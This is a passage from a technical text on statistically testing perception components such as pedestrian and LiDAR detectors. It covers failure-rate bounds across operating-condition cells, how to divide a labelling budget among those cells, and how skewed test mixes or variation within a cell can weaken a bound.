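Nobody has proved that the Fay–Feuer limit always keeps its stated confidence. Talih and colleagues simulated 95 percent intervals for about 26,400 combinations of US county, population group and cause of death with at least ten deaths. By their criterion, which allows for simulation error, coverage was too low in 14 of them, all with at least 100 deaths. These were two-sided intervals, so they only indirectly support a one-sided 95 percent bound. Two variants with narrower intervals had low coverage much more often when the standard deviation of the ratios w_c/n_c was above half their mean. In the pedestrian example the standard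 deviation is larger than the mean, so the original method is safer.

Election auditors have a more general method. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) describes it for checking statewide results in Colorado, where most counties could compare individual ballots with the machine's record of them and a few could not. The audit had to combine samples from the two groups of counties, which called for different tests.

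For the detector, the testers want to reject the claim that the overall failure rate is at least L. If the claim is true, L can be split into six cell limits L_c, with Σ w_c × L_c = L, such that every cell's failure rate is at or above its limit. For each possible split, the testers compute a p-value for each cell and combine the six into one. They reject the claim only if the combined p-value is at most d for every split. They can use different tests in different cells, for example counting single frames in day-dry and whole sequences in night-rain.

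Ottoboni and colleagues combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which compares −2 Σ ln(p-value) with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom per cell. This works badly when six small samples contain no failures. Fisher's method then rules out a set of cell failure rates only if they give the clean result a probability below about 0.003 percent, while the joint bound requires only a probability below 5 percent. The upper bound from Fisher's method is 2.1 percent, which is higher than the sum of the corrected cell bounds. Ottoboni and colleagues note that p-values can be combined in other ways.

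Testers who want to look at the results as they come in can use the running score from Wald's method. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* describes how Spertus, Sridhar and Stark multiply such scores across groups. For each possible split of the limit among the six cells, the testers keep one score per cell and multiply the six scores. They accept the detector once the smallest product over all splits reaches 20. If the overall failure rate is at or above the limit, at least one split has a product whose expected value never rises, so the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent.

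### Uncertain shares

The joint bound is only as good as the shares. If the testers estimate them from recorded driving, they can use an upper limit for each share instead of the estimate and set aside part of the error probability for it. Suppose that they allow 1 percent for a wrong share and 4 percent for the failure test, and find a day-dry share of at most 0.65. The bound rises from 0.60 to

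ln(1/0.04) × 0.65/299 = 0.70 percent.

The shares come from dependent data as well. Two weeks of recording contain 14 days of weather, however many frames the camera takes.

When tests are allocated in proportion to the expected shares, the bound is most sensitive to errors in the shares of rare cells. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with five classes and 3,000 tests without failures, allocated this way, which yields an upper bound of 0.1 percent. One class has an expected share of 0.002 and therefore gets 6 tests. If its true share is 0.102, the bound rises to 4.0 percent, forty times as high. Ehrenberger's formula gives about 0.6 percent for this case (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.2), so it misses most of the increase.

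Extra tests can guard against a cell's share being larger than expected. If the share may exceed its expected value by Δ, the testers add N × Δ inputs in that cell, where N is the planned total. In the five-class example, 300 extra tests in the rare class lower the bound to 0.22 percent, even if the additional frequency falls on the class that is then the worst. With 300 extra tests in every class, the bound stays at 0.1 percent as long as no share is more than 0.1 above its expected value.

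In the pedestrian example, if the night-fog share is 0.06 instead of 0.01 and the day-dry share is 0.05 lower, the bound rises from 0.17 to 0.92 percent when the 1,794 inputs were allocated in proportion to the original shares. Ninety additional night-fog inputs would have kept it at 0.17 percent. With 299 inputs in every cell, the same shift lowers the bound to 0.55 percent, because day-dry is less common and night-fog has plenty of inputs.

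Sometimes the testers know only that no share exceeds some maximum. They then need

n_c = ln(1/d) × (largest possible share)/L

inputs in every cell. If no cell can account for more than 70 percent of operation, 210 clean inputs per cell support an overall limit of 1 percent. If nothing is known about the shares, the maximum is 1 and the number is 300, about the same as for a single cell.

### Limits that hold under any mix

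The shares add up to 1, so the overall rate never exceeds the largest cell rate:

Σ w_c × p_c ≤ max p_c.

If the failure rate in every cell meets a limit, the overall rate also meets it for any mix of cells, provided nothing changes within the cells. Testers can claim that the overall rate meets the limit without knowing what share of cases falls in each cell.

A detector can meet an overall limit without meeting it in every cell. Wiesbrock gives an example in which a train's detector is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 10⁸. It misses 1 in 10¹⁰ people with light skin and 2 in 10⁸ with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 10⁸, close enough for Wiesbrock to count the requirement as met. Wiesbrock considers this unacceptable on ethical and legal grounds and demands that the detector meet the limit for each group separately. An overall limit also gives a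 pedestrian on a foggy night little protection. If foggy nights make up 1 percent of cases, a 50 percent failure rate in that cell adds only half a percentage point to the average.

The testers can also bound the failure rate for part of the ODD, such as night driving. They divide the three night shares by their sum, 0.25, and get 0.76 for dry, 0.20 for rain and 0.04 for fog. After 299 failure-free inputs per cell, the joint bound for night driving is 0.76 percent, somewhat higher than the bound for the whole ODD.

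### Operation that falls in no cell

If the testers count every input outside the six cells as a failure, the overall bound is the share of such inputs, w_0, plus the bound for the rest. When snow, which is outside the cells, appears in 0.5 percent of frames, testing 299 inputs per cell with no failures gives an overall bound of about 1.1 percent, which is above the limit. Dividing the same 1,794 inputs among the cells in proportion to their shares gives about 0.67 percent.

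A cell without test inputs has the same effect. If the testers have no night-fog frames, that cell's full 1 percent share goes into the bound, which becomes 1.6 percent, and no weighting can make up for the missing frames.

The share w_0 of frames outside the six cells also needs evidence, and the zero-failure formula can bound it. If 5,000 frames drawn at random from operation all fall in one of the six cells, w_0 is at most 0.06 percent at 95 percent confidence. A person or a reliable program only has to sort the frames, without judging whether the detector was right, so this test takes less work than a failure test of the same size. Its error probability still counts towards the total for the combined bound.

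Testers can also define a cell for all inputs that fall outside the other cells. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, do this in a template for safety arguments about perception. Their nominal condition includes every situation to which none of the named conditions applies. However, an unrecognised difficulty also ends up in the nominal cell, where easy inputs can hide it. They propose splitting this cell further in future work.

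A partition can miss dangerous scenarios as well as visual conditions. Salay and colleagues mention a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, and suggest the remaining 0.6 percent as a starting point for the uncovered part. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers. The figure is also a fraction of crashes, so it must be multiplied by a crash rate before it can be added to a failure rate per frame.

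### A worked case with two cells

Salay and colleagues apply their template to PointPillars, the same kind of LiDAR detector that Patel and Jung tested. In their scenario, a car must brake as it approaches a stopped vehicle. Its tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses a vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row. From physics and simulation, they conclude that an interruption of braking becomes dangerous after about half a second, or five more frames. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. As a cautious simplification, they count any 14 misses as a crash, even if scattered.

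The test frames come from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and fall into two cells. Crowded scenes have more than ten objects within 40 metres, and all other scenes are nominal. Each failure-rate bound is the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval from the normal approximation.

| | Nominal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
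| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the cell's share | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The combined failure rate is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, and the crowded cell accounts for 89 percent of it. Salay and colleagues had assumed that crowded scenes would cause more misses, but the detector did slightly better there. The cell's contribution is large because its sample is small. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the upper bound on that rate would be about 5.9 percent, and the contribution would shrink by a factor of nearly 800.

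The calculation also understates the uncertainty. The paper justifies the normal approximation by a sample of more than 30 frames, but a miss rate of 4.5 percent in 67 frames means only three misses. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound at the same confidence is 15.4 percent instead of 11.0, which raises the chance of 14 misses from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. The total becomes 1.6 × 10⁻³, sixteen times the published figure, and 99 percent of it comes from the crowded cell. The exact bound for the nominal cell is only slightly higher than the approximate one and hardly changes the result.

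Salay and colleagues multiply the total by the chance that a given frame ends such an approach, assuming one approach every 500 metres. Their bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame allows one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. The bound from the exact interval allows one in about 315 kilometres. Both figures combine several worst-case assumptions, so they don't estimate how often the car would crash, but they show how far the test is from supporting a safety claim.

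The total also combines four one-sided bounds, two on miss rates and two on shares, each with an error probability of 0.5 percent. The combined confidence is therefore 98 percent, not 99. Salay and colleagues say the treatment of confidence throughout the argument needs more work.

A larger problem is that the step from single frames to 14 misses assumes that the misses in one approach are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate for typical cars. For an unusual car, they expect that one miss would probably mean a miss in every later frame, and they propose a separate formula for such cars.

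The combined failure rate depends heavily on whether misses are independent from frame to frame. If they are independent and the rate is exactly the observed 5.2 percent, the detector misses at least 14 of 55 frames in about 6 approaches out of 10 million. If the rate is 5.2 percent because the detector always misses one kind of car and always finds the others, it misses that many frames in about 5 approaches out of 100. A set of single frames cannot show which case is true. Even if only one stopped car in 1,000 were invisible to the detector, this would add 10⁻³ to the combined failure rate, ten times the published bound.

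The test frames may also depend on each other. If the 67 crowded frames come from a few drives, they provide less evidence than 67 independent frames would, and even the exact bound of 15.4 percent is too low.

Testers can avoid assuming independence within an approach by treating each whole approach as one trial, which fails if the detector misses at least 14 frames. Showing a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁴ per approach at 95 percent confidence then takes about 30,000 independent approaches to stopped cars, in the proportions found in real traffic, with no failures.

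## Dividing a test budget among the cells

Labeling takes time and money, so most teams know how many inputs they can label before they decide how to divide them among the cells. A team that can label 1,794 inputs could put 299 in each of six cells, but the best division depends on whether the testers want a precise overall failure rate, a bound in every cell, or as many failures as possible for the developers to learn from.

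### Dividing for a precise overall rate

Take a detector with two cells. The common cell makes up 90 percent of operation and has a failure rate of 0.1 percent. The rare cell makes up the other 10 percent and has a rate of 5 percent, so the overall rate is 0.59 percent. The testers can label 2,000 inputs.

Proportional allocation gives each cell inputs in proportion to its share, and equal allocation gives every cell the same number. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, also takes account of how much the results vary inside each cell. A single pass-or-fail result in cell c has the standard deviation

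s_c = √(p_c(1 − p_c)),

and the rule makes n_c proportional to w_c × s_c.

The rule follows from the variance of the stratified estimate, Σ w_c² × s_c²/n_c. One more input in cell c lowers this variance by

w_c² × s_c²/n_c − w_c² × s_c²/(n_c + 1) = w_c² × s_c²/(n_c(n_c + 1)).

If an extra input reduces the variance more in one cell than in another, testers can improve the estimate by moving inputs to that cell. At the best division, an extra input therefore reduces the variance by about the same amount in every cell. Then n_c(n_c + 1), which is close to n_c², is proportional to w_c² × s_c², so n_c is proportional to w_c × s_c. With a total of N inputs, the variance is (Σ w_c × s_c)²/N. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that testers can also assign inputs one at a time, each to the cell with the largest reduction, and reach the best whole-number division at every budget.

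| Division of 2,000 inputs | Common cell | Rare cell | Standard error (percentage points) | Variance relative to plain random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | about 1,800 | about 200 | 0.171 | 100% |
| Proportional | 1,800 | 200 | 0.168 | 96% |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.113 | 44% |
| Neyman | 1,132 | 868 | 0.112 | 43% |

Proportional allocation cuts the variance by only 4 percent. Neyman allocation cuts it by 57 percent and puts 43 percent of the inputs in the rare cell.

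Proportional allocation gains so little because all it removes is the luck in how many inputs land in each cell. The variance it saves is

Σ w_c × (p_c − p)²/N,

and squaring makes small failure rates tiny. As a fraction of the variance under plain random sampling, the saving can never exceed the highest failure rate of any cell, which is 5 percent here. If both failure rates were ten times as high, proportional allocation would save 39 percent.

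Equal allocation did well in this example by luck. Suppose the six cells of the pedestrian detector have the failure rates in the next table.

| Cell | Share w_c | Assumed failure rate | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| day-dry | 0.60 | 0.1% | 1,076 | 299 | 735 |
| day-rain | 0.12 | 0.3% | 215 | 299 | 254 |
| day-fog | 0.03 | 1% | 54 | 299 | 116 |
| night-dry | 0.19 | 0.3% | 341 | 299 | 403 |
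| night-rain | 0.05 | 1.3% | 90 | 299 | 220 |
| night-fog | 0.01 | 3% | 18 | 299 | 66 |
| Variance relative to plain random sampling | | | 99% | 120% | 77% |

Equal allocation is now worse than not dividing the inputs at all, because the day-dry cell makes up 60 percent of operation but gets only a sixth of the inputs.

Some inputs may also cost more to collect than others, since a team may wait weeks for a foggy night. Morikawa and colleagues' rule for this case divides w_c × s_c by the square root of the cost per input. If a night-fog frame costs 16 times as much as a frame from any other cell, the night-fog cell should get a quarter as many inputs, relative to the other cells, as it would if costs were equal.

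### Dividing for bounds

Neyman allocation can leave a small cell with too few inputs for a useful bound on its failure rate. Even if none of the 66 night-fog inputs fails, they cannot support an upper bound below 4.4 percent. Morikawa and colleagues warn that dividing the budget to optimise one average can neglect small groups that matter for safety, and they advise a minimum number of inputs for each group.

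Neyman allocation isn't the best choice for an overall bound after a clean test either. With 1,794 clean inputs, it gives a joint bound of 0.24 percent, compared with 0.17 percent for proportional allocation. Neyman allocation puts fewer inputs in day-dry because the assumed failure rate there is low, but the bound has to allow for a higher one.

If the testers want to show that every cell meets the same limit, inputs beyond the minimum of 299 per cell help most in the cells whose failure rates are closest to the limit. Suppose five cells have a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the sixth has 0.5 percent, and the testers have 5,080 inputs. An equal division gives each cell 846, enough for the test that allows three failures, and the detector has about a 44 percent chance of passing in all six cells. Putting 628 inputs in each of the five good cells, allowing two failures in each, and about 1,940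 in the weak one, allowing 12, raises the chance to about 70 percent.

### Dividing to find failures

To collect as many failures as possible, the testers would put every input in the cell with the highest failure rate. In the two-cell example, 2,000 inputs from the rare cell would produce about 100 failures, compared with about 12 from a plain random sample. But they would learn nothing about the common cell, and they usually don't know beforehand which cell has the highest failure rate.

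Software testers have long argued over whether dividing inputs into cells helps. Random testing draws from all inputs at once, while partition testing draws some from every cell. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos found in simulations that random testing often did nearly as well as partition testing. Weyuker and Jeng proved in 1991 that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing, depending on where the failures are, but is never worse if all cells are the same size and get the same number of inputs.

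Chen and Yu extended this result in 1994 to cells of any size, provided that each cell gets inputs in proportion to its size. The proof is short. With n_c = w_c × N, partition testing finds no failure with probability

Π (1 − p_c)^(w_c × N).

A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean, so Π (1 − p_c)^(w_c) is at most Σ w_c × (1 − p_c), which is 1 − p. The chance of finding no failures is therefore at most (1 − p)^N, the chance under random testing.

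The following chances of finding at least one failure are for 200 inputs.

| Failure rates | Random testing | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in the common cell, 5% in the rare one | 69.4% | 70.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.5% in the common cell, none in the rare one | 59.4% | 59.4% | 39.4% |

Proportional allocation is safe but gains almost nothing. Equal allocation gains a lot if the failures are concentrated in a small cell, but loses a lot if they are in the large one. The first case is close to the uniform cells that Hamlet and Taylor examined in 1990.

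*PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the guarantee for proportional allocation holds however the testers draw the cells. It proves a similar guarantee for metamorphic testing, in which testers check a relation between several outputs because they don't know the correct answer to any single input. Proportional allocations are rarely whole numbers. With 50 inputs, the night-fog cell's share is half an input, and the exact guarantee no longer applies once the testers round.

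Testers looking for new kinds of failure can also use the results so far to decide where to continue. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrows methods that ecologists use to count species. He criticises Google's testing service for open-source programs because it gives each program about the same time, although testing some of them stopped making progress after a few hours. He estimates how much is still undiscovered from the number of kinds of behaviour seen only once or twice. If three kinds of miss have each appeared exactly once in 300 night-rain frames, the chance that the next frame shows a new kind is about 3 in 300.

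### A pilot and a main test

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. Testers commonly solve this with a two-stage plan. They run a small pilot in every cell to estimate the standard deviations, then divide the remaining inputs accordingly.

This goes wrong if a cell has no failures in the pilot, because its estimated standard deviation is then zero and the rule allocates no further inputs to it. Suppose the testers in the two-cell example use 100 pilot inputs per cell. There is a 90 percent chance that the common cell has no failures, in which case the rule allocates the other 1,800 inputs to the rare cell. After 100 inputs without a failure, the upper bound on the common cell's failure rate is 3.0 percent, and a rate that high would add 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate.

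One remedy is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each pilot. If the rare cell had 5 misses, the estimated rates become 1.0 and 5.9 percent, and the rare cell gets 419 of the 2,000 inputs. Under the true failure rates, this division gives a variance 44 percent below that of plain random sampling, compared with 57 percent below if the true rates were known in advance. Setting a minimum number of inputs per cell gives further protection.

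Morikawa and colleagues simulated five cells, with shares running from 50 percent down to 1 percent and failure rates from 2 percent up to 35 percent. For budgets of 100 to 2,000 inputs, they compared each method's squared error with that of Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. A two-stage plan with a small pilot had 3.8 to 37.9 times the error of Neyman allocation, while equal allocation, which needs no pilot, had 1.4 to 1.5 times the error. A greedy rule that updated its estimates after every input and always chose the cell that looked most useful did worst, with up to 79 times the error.

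Their own method also recomputes after every input, but it draws a plausible variance for each cell at random instead of using the estimated variance. It then picks the cell where another input would help most under those draws. The draws vary widely for a cell with few inputs, so every cell gets another chance to be tested even if its first inputs show no failures. This method stayed within about 15 percent of the best achievable error.

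### Keeping the bound valid

The pilot results determine how many inputs each cell gets, so the fixed-sample bounds don't hold for the pilot and main test combined. The easiest solution is to use the pilot only for planning. The testers then draw fresh inputs for the main test, in numbers they fix beforehand, and compute the exact or joint bound from the main test alone. In the two-cell example, this excludes 200 of the 2,000 inputs from the bound.

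If testers want to keep adjusting how they divide the budget as results come in, they need bounds that hold at every sample size. Ray and Thakkar compute a confidence sequence for each region of the input space and divide the error probability by the maximum number of regions, which they fix before the run. The overall interval adds up the regions' errors, weighted by their shares, and stays valid however the testers choose the next region and whenever they stop.

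Testers who only need to show that every cell meets its limit can keep one running score per cell, using Wald's method with the full 5 percent error probability for each. They may give the next input to any cell, as long as they choose the cell before seeing the result. This lets them use the inputs that clean cells don't need on the cells that have had failures.

The random-draw method of Morikawa and colleagues has a weaker guarantee. They prove that, as the number of inputs grows without limit, its division of the budget approaches the best one and its estimate approaches a normal distribution. This is useful for a precise estimate, but it doesn't provide a safety bound from a few hundred inputs with two or three failures.

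### Estimating accuracy from few labels

Researchers who evaluate neural networks often have a large pool of inputs but can label only a few hundred. They usually divide the pool into cells, which they call strata, using a signal that predicts errors, such as the network's confidence, rather than attributes like weather. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) compared random and stratified sampling for classifiers and proposed two practical ways of applying the optimal allocation. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) tried confidence-based strata with proportional allocation but described the method as fragile. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, which searches for wrong predictions while it estimates accuracy.

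*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight methods on 11 networks with 200 labels each, repeating every run 30 times. The table gives the average number of wrong predictions that four of the methods found when using confidence as the signal, on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
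|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Ten strata with Neyman allocation | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Each image's chance proportional to the network's uncertainty | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Most methods, including plain random sampling, estimated the accuracy about equally well. DeepEST found the most errors on MNIST but was one of two methods that estimated the accuracy worse. Choosing images in proportion to uncertainty was a good compromise, although random and stratified sampling gave better estimates on CIFAR-100.

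Methods that favour uncertain images correct for this by weighting each error by the inverse of the image's chance of selection. An error on an image with a hundredth of the average chance counts as a hundred errors, so a single mistake on an image the model was confident about can make the estimate spike. Guerriero and colleagues found such spikes in the other method that estimated poorly, which first picks a stratum by its total uncertainty and then an image from it.

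In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested an image classifier on many tasks and found that stratification reduced the number of labels needed by anywhere from nothing to about tenfold. A tenfold saving requires strata that sharply separate right answers from wrong ones, and under proportional allocation the classifier would have to be wrong at least nine times out of ten in one of them. Weather and lighting don't separate a good detector's misses from its detections nearly that well.

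Neyman allocation beats proportional allocation when testers know the standard deviations, but Fogliato and colleagues had to predict them and sometimes did worse than with random sampling. On one collection of photographs, their rule gave too few labels to the images on which the classifier was most confident, even though its results on those images varied considerably. They recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only if the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that answers with a predicted accuracy of 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time.

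A more recent method, from *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gets closer to the ideal division. It has a smaller, cheaper model answer each question ten times, then sorts the questions by how much the meaning of the answers varies. On four benchmarks, it needed 15 to 28 percent fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision, for example 144 instead of 200.

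They also compared ways of dividing the labels among the same five strata. The average squared error, relative to random sampling, was 90.9 percent with equal allocation, 91.4 percent with proportional allocation, 83.7 percent with their approximate Neyman rule and 82.8 percent with the true standard deviations. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, since at a budget of 100 labels the approximation's error was five points lower than with the true values, probably because of noise in the simulation.

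Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation to avoid empty strata. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong answer is at most 0.5, so one of two equally large strata can get at most two thirds more labels than the other. This mild departure from proportional allocation produced most of the available gain.

Morikawa and colleagues also tested their method on real data, using a classifier that sorts online comments. They formed five strata by confidence, with error rates from 31 percent down to 2 percent. Their method's squared error stayed within about 8 percent of the best achievable, while equal allocation's was up to 21 percent above it. The two-stage plan's squared error was 1.3 times the best achievable at 100 labels and almost 16 times at 2,000, because extra labels do little to reduce its error once it has stopped sampling a stratum.

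For the pedestrian detector, testers still need a signal that predicts misses before anyone labels the frames, because a detector reports no confidence for a person it hasn't found. They could run a second, stronger detector and sort the frames by whether the two disagree. Fogliato and colleagues caution that such predictions may be poor on data unlike the training data, and that Neyman allocation can then give a much less precise estimate than proportional allocation.

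## How variation inside a cell undoes its bound

Every input in the night-rain cell shows a pedestrian in the dark and rain, but the inputs still differ a great deal. One shows a woman under a street lamp at a city crossing, and another shows a man in a dark coat on an unlit country road. A detector may find the woman almost every time but often miss the man. In one case, such variation within a cell does not undermine its bound.

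### A mixed cell and a representative test

Suppose the cell contains several kinds of input. Kind j makes up a share q_j of the cell's operation, and the detector fails on it with probability f_j. An input that testers draw at random from the cell's operational distribution is of kind j with probability q_j and then fails with probability f_j. Its overall chance of failure is

Σ q_j × f_j = p_c.

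Each independent draw from the cell fails with the same probability p_c, so the number of failures in n_c draws follows a binomial distribution, even if some inputs are more likely to fail than others. The zero-failure formula and the Clopper–Pearson bound require only this. After 299 draws with no failures, the cell's failure rate is at most 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, whether the detector misses 1 percent of every kind of input or misses every input of one rare kind and no others.

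Random draws from operation include each kind of input at its natural frequency, so the testers don't have to know which kinds exist or how common they are. For a test that ends with no failures, fixing the number of inputs of each kind in proportion to its share works at least as well, because it is at least as likely as random draws to expose a failure.

### A test set with the wrong mix

Now suppose that unlit rural roads account for 10 percent of night-rain inputs in operation but only 1 percent of the test set, perhaps because the recording cars rarely left the city. The detector misses 20 percent of pedestrians on unlit rural roads and 0.1 percent elsewhere. Its true failure rate in the cell is

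0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 2.1%,

more than twice the limit. In the test set, its rate is only 0.3 percent, so it often passes the 299-input test.

| Unlit rural roads in the test set | Failure rate in the test mix | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in operation) | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 41% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 74% |

As with the pictures of cats and dogs, a larger test makes the problem worse. With 773 inputs and three failures allowed, this detector passes about 80 percent of the time when rural roads make up 1 percent of the test set.

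Testers can also introduce a wrong mix without noticing. To build a concrete test case for a train, Wiesbrock first draws a class, such as a range of curve radii, according to how common it is, and then picks a value uniformly from that range. In the pedestrian example, a tester might place people uniformly between 40 and 80 metres. Suppose the detector misses 0.1 percent of those below 60 metres and 1.5 percent of those beyond. The test then measures a rate of 0.8 percent. But if 80 percent of the real pedestrians in this range are beyond 60 metres, the true rate is 1.2 percent.

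Driving data show how much difference the mix can make. Patel and Jung chose a threshold on clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, meant to keep the average share of wrong detections within 10 percent. In one of their five random splits of the data, the share was 9 percent in clear weather and 17 percent in rain. Had they treated daylight as a single cell, the average would have exceeded the limit once rain made up more than about an eighth of the frames. Rain made up 18 percent of their daylight frames, so the result for such a cell would have depended mainly on where and when the cars had driven. The rain frames come from only 24 scenes, so the 17 percent is uncertain.

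Their rain cell also mixes different conditions. It includes every scene whose written description contains the word "rain", which doesn't indicate how heavy the rain was or whether rain was falling or the road was only wet. Some clear scenes may also have wet roads, and the clear and rainy scenes differ in location and traffic.

### Multiplying the bound by the largest ratio

Testers who know roughly how far their mix is from operation can correct the bound. Write t_j for the share of kind j in the test set and R for the largest ratio q_j/t_j over all kinds. Then

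p_c = Σ t_j × (q_j/t_j) × f_j ≤ R × Σ t_j × f_j.

The last sum is the failure rate in the test mix, which the test bounds. If that rate is at most U, the rate in operation is at most R × U. For the rural roads, R is 0.10/0.01 = 10, so the detector's failure rate of 0.3 percent in the test mix gives a ceiling of 3 percent, above the true 2.1 percent. For the uniformly placed pedestrians, R is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the ceiling is 1.3 percent, close to the true 1.2 percent.

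To support a 1 percent limit, the test must now show a rate of 1/R percent in its own mix, so the price is roughly proportional to R:

| Largest ratio R | Clean inputs for a 1 percent limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 1.5 | 448 |
| 2 | 598 |
| 5 | 1,497 |
| 10 | 2,995 |

With 2,995 inputs, the detector that fails on rural roads passes about once in 8,000 attempts.

The ratio is infinite if the test set is missing some kind of input, but testers can allow for this. If kinds of input with a ratio above R make up at most a share e of operation, the failure rate is at most R × U + e, even if the detector fails on every input of those kinds. With R = 1.5 and e = 0.3 percent, showing that the failure rate is at most 1 percent takes 641 test inputs without a failure.

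Böhme's count of kinds seen only once gives a rough estimate of e. If six combinations of road type, distance, clothing and posture each occur exactly once in 299 night-rain frames, the chance that the next frame shows a new combination is about 2 percent, which already exceeds the limit. But the estimate applies only to further frames from the same source. Cars that never leave the city will record fewer and fewer new combinations, so the estimate will fall even though the data contain no rural roads.

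Evidence for R has to come from operation, for example from unlabelled fleet recordings sorted by kind of road. Kläs and colleagues list representative test inputs among the claims that a safety argument must support with evidence. They add that removing all such data problems would usually cost far more than is reasonable, so the argument should quantify them. They do this for wrong labels and leave biased and incomplete data sets to later work. R would fit into their calculation. With R = 1.2, their stop-sign detector would be allowed to miss about 120 signs in 100,000 images instead of 148.

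### What an average allows in one part of the cell

A correct bound on the cell still promises little about any one part of it. If the failure rate of the cell is at most U, a part with share q can contribute at most U, so its own rate satisfies

f ≤ U/q.

The failure rate in one part of a cell could be as high as the cell's bound divided by that part's share of the cell, because the detector could be perfect everywhere else. If the bound for night-rain is 1 percent, the detector could miss one in ten pedestrians in a part that makes up 10 percent of the cell, and all of them in a part that makes up 1 percent.

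| Share of the part | Highest rate that a 1 percent bound allows | Inputs from the part among 299 | Bound from these inputs alone, if none failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 150 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 15 | 18% |
| 2% | 50% | 6 | 39% |
| 1% | 100% | 3 | 63% |

The last column shows that U/q is only moderately pessimistic. If testers had decided in advance to count the 30 rural-road inputs separately, they would have gotten almost the same bound, because 30 inputs without a failure cannot support a much lower one.

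One advantage of the U/q limit over separate counts is that it holds for all parts at once, including parts identified only after the test, because it follows from the cell's rate being at most U. To show that no part with a share of 10 percent or more has a failure rate above 1 percent, testers need U = 0.1 percent and therefore 2,995 clean random inputs from the cell.

Testing ten named parts of equal size with 299 inputs each takes 2,990 inputs, about as many as random draws from the whole cell would take. Naming a part saves many inputs only if the part is rare. For a part that makes up 1 percent of the cell, testers would need 29,956 random draws from the whole cell, but only 299 inputs if they can go out and record that part directly.

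Testers must still draw the inputs for a part of the cell as they occur within that part. Wiesbrock, who requires separate proof for each group of people a train might meet, does this by fixing the group and drawing everything else from its conditional distribution given that group. A test of unlit rural roads would likewise use the distances, speeds and clothing usual on those roads, which can differ from those in the rest of the cell.

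### One input for the whole cell

Software testers often go further and let a single input represent its class, which is called equivalence-class testing. This makes sense for a tax program that runs the same code for every income between two thresholds. If the program computes the right tax for one income in the band, it probably does so for the others too, apart from those at the edges. A neural network has no separate code for rainy nights, so success on one rainy-night frame is weak evidence of success on another.

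Hamlet and Taylor asked in 1990 how much confidence a tester gains when every test in a partitioned suite succeeds. The result for one input extends to its class only if the program fails on all inputs in the class or on none. Testers define the classes from a description of what the program should do, and faults may not follow the same boundaries. Without evidence that the program behaves uniformly across a class, a successful test gives no more evidence than a success on one random draw from it. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing is clearly better than random testing only if testers draw the classes narrowly around faults they expect, and that successful tests on ordinary partitions add little confidence.

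If the testers try the pedestrian detector on one input in each of the six cells and it finds all six pedestrians, the joint bound on its overall failure rate is 65 percent. Six inputs drawn at random from all of operation, also with no failures, give a bound of 39 percent. The partition weakens the evidence because five of the six inputs come from cells that together make up only 40 percent of operation.

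Böhme reports a stronger version of their conclusion, that a tester who finds no failure can't claim with any confidence that none exists, however long the testing goes on. This is true of the claim that a program never fails, but random draws do support a weaker claim, a bound on the failure rate.

### Splitting until the rates look equal

In classical partition testing, two inputs from the same class must be equally suitable for revealing a given error. For a learned component, Wiesbrock asks only that the failure rate be about the same throughout the class. He calls this the uniformity hypothesis and proposes splitting the classes until it is likely to hold.

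Two of the problems above would disappear if the failure rate were the same throughout the cell. If the detector misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians on every kind of road, a test set with too few rural roads still gives 0.5 percent, and no part of the cell has a higher miss rate than the average.

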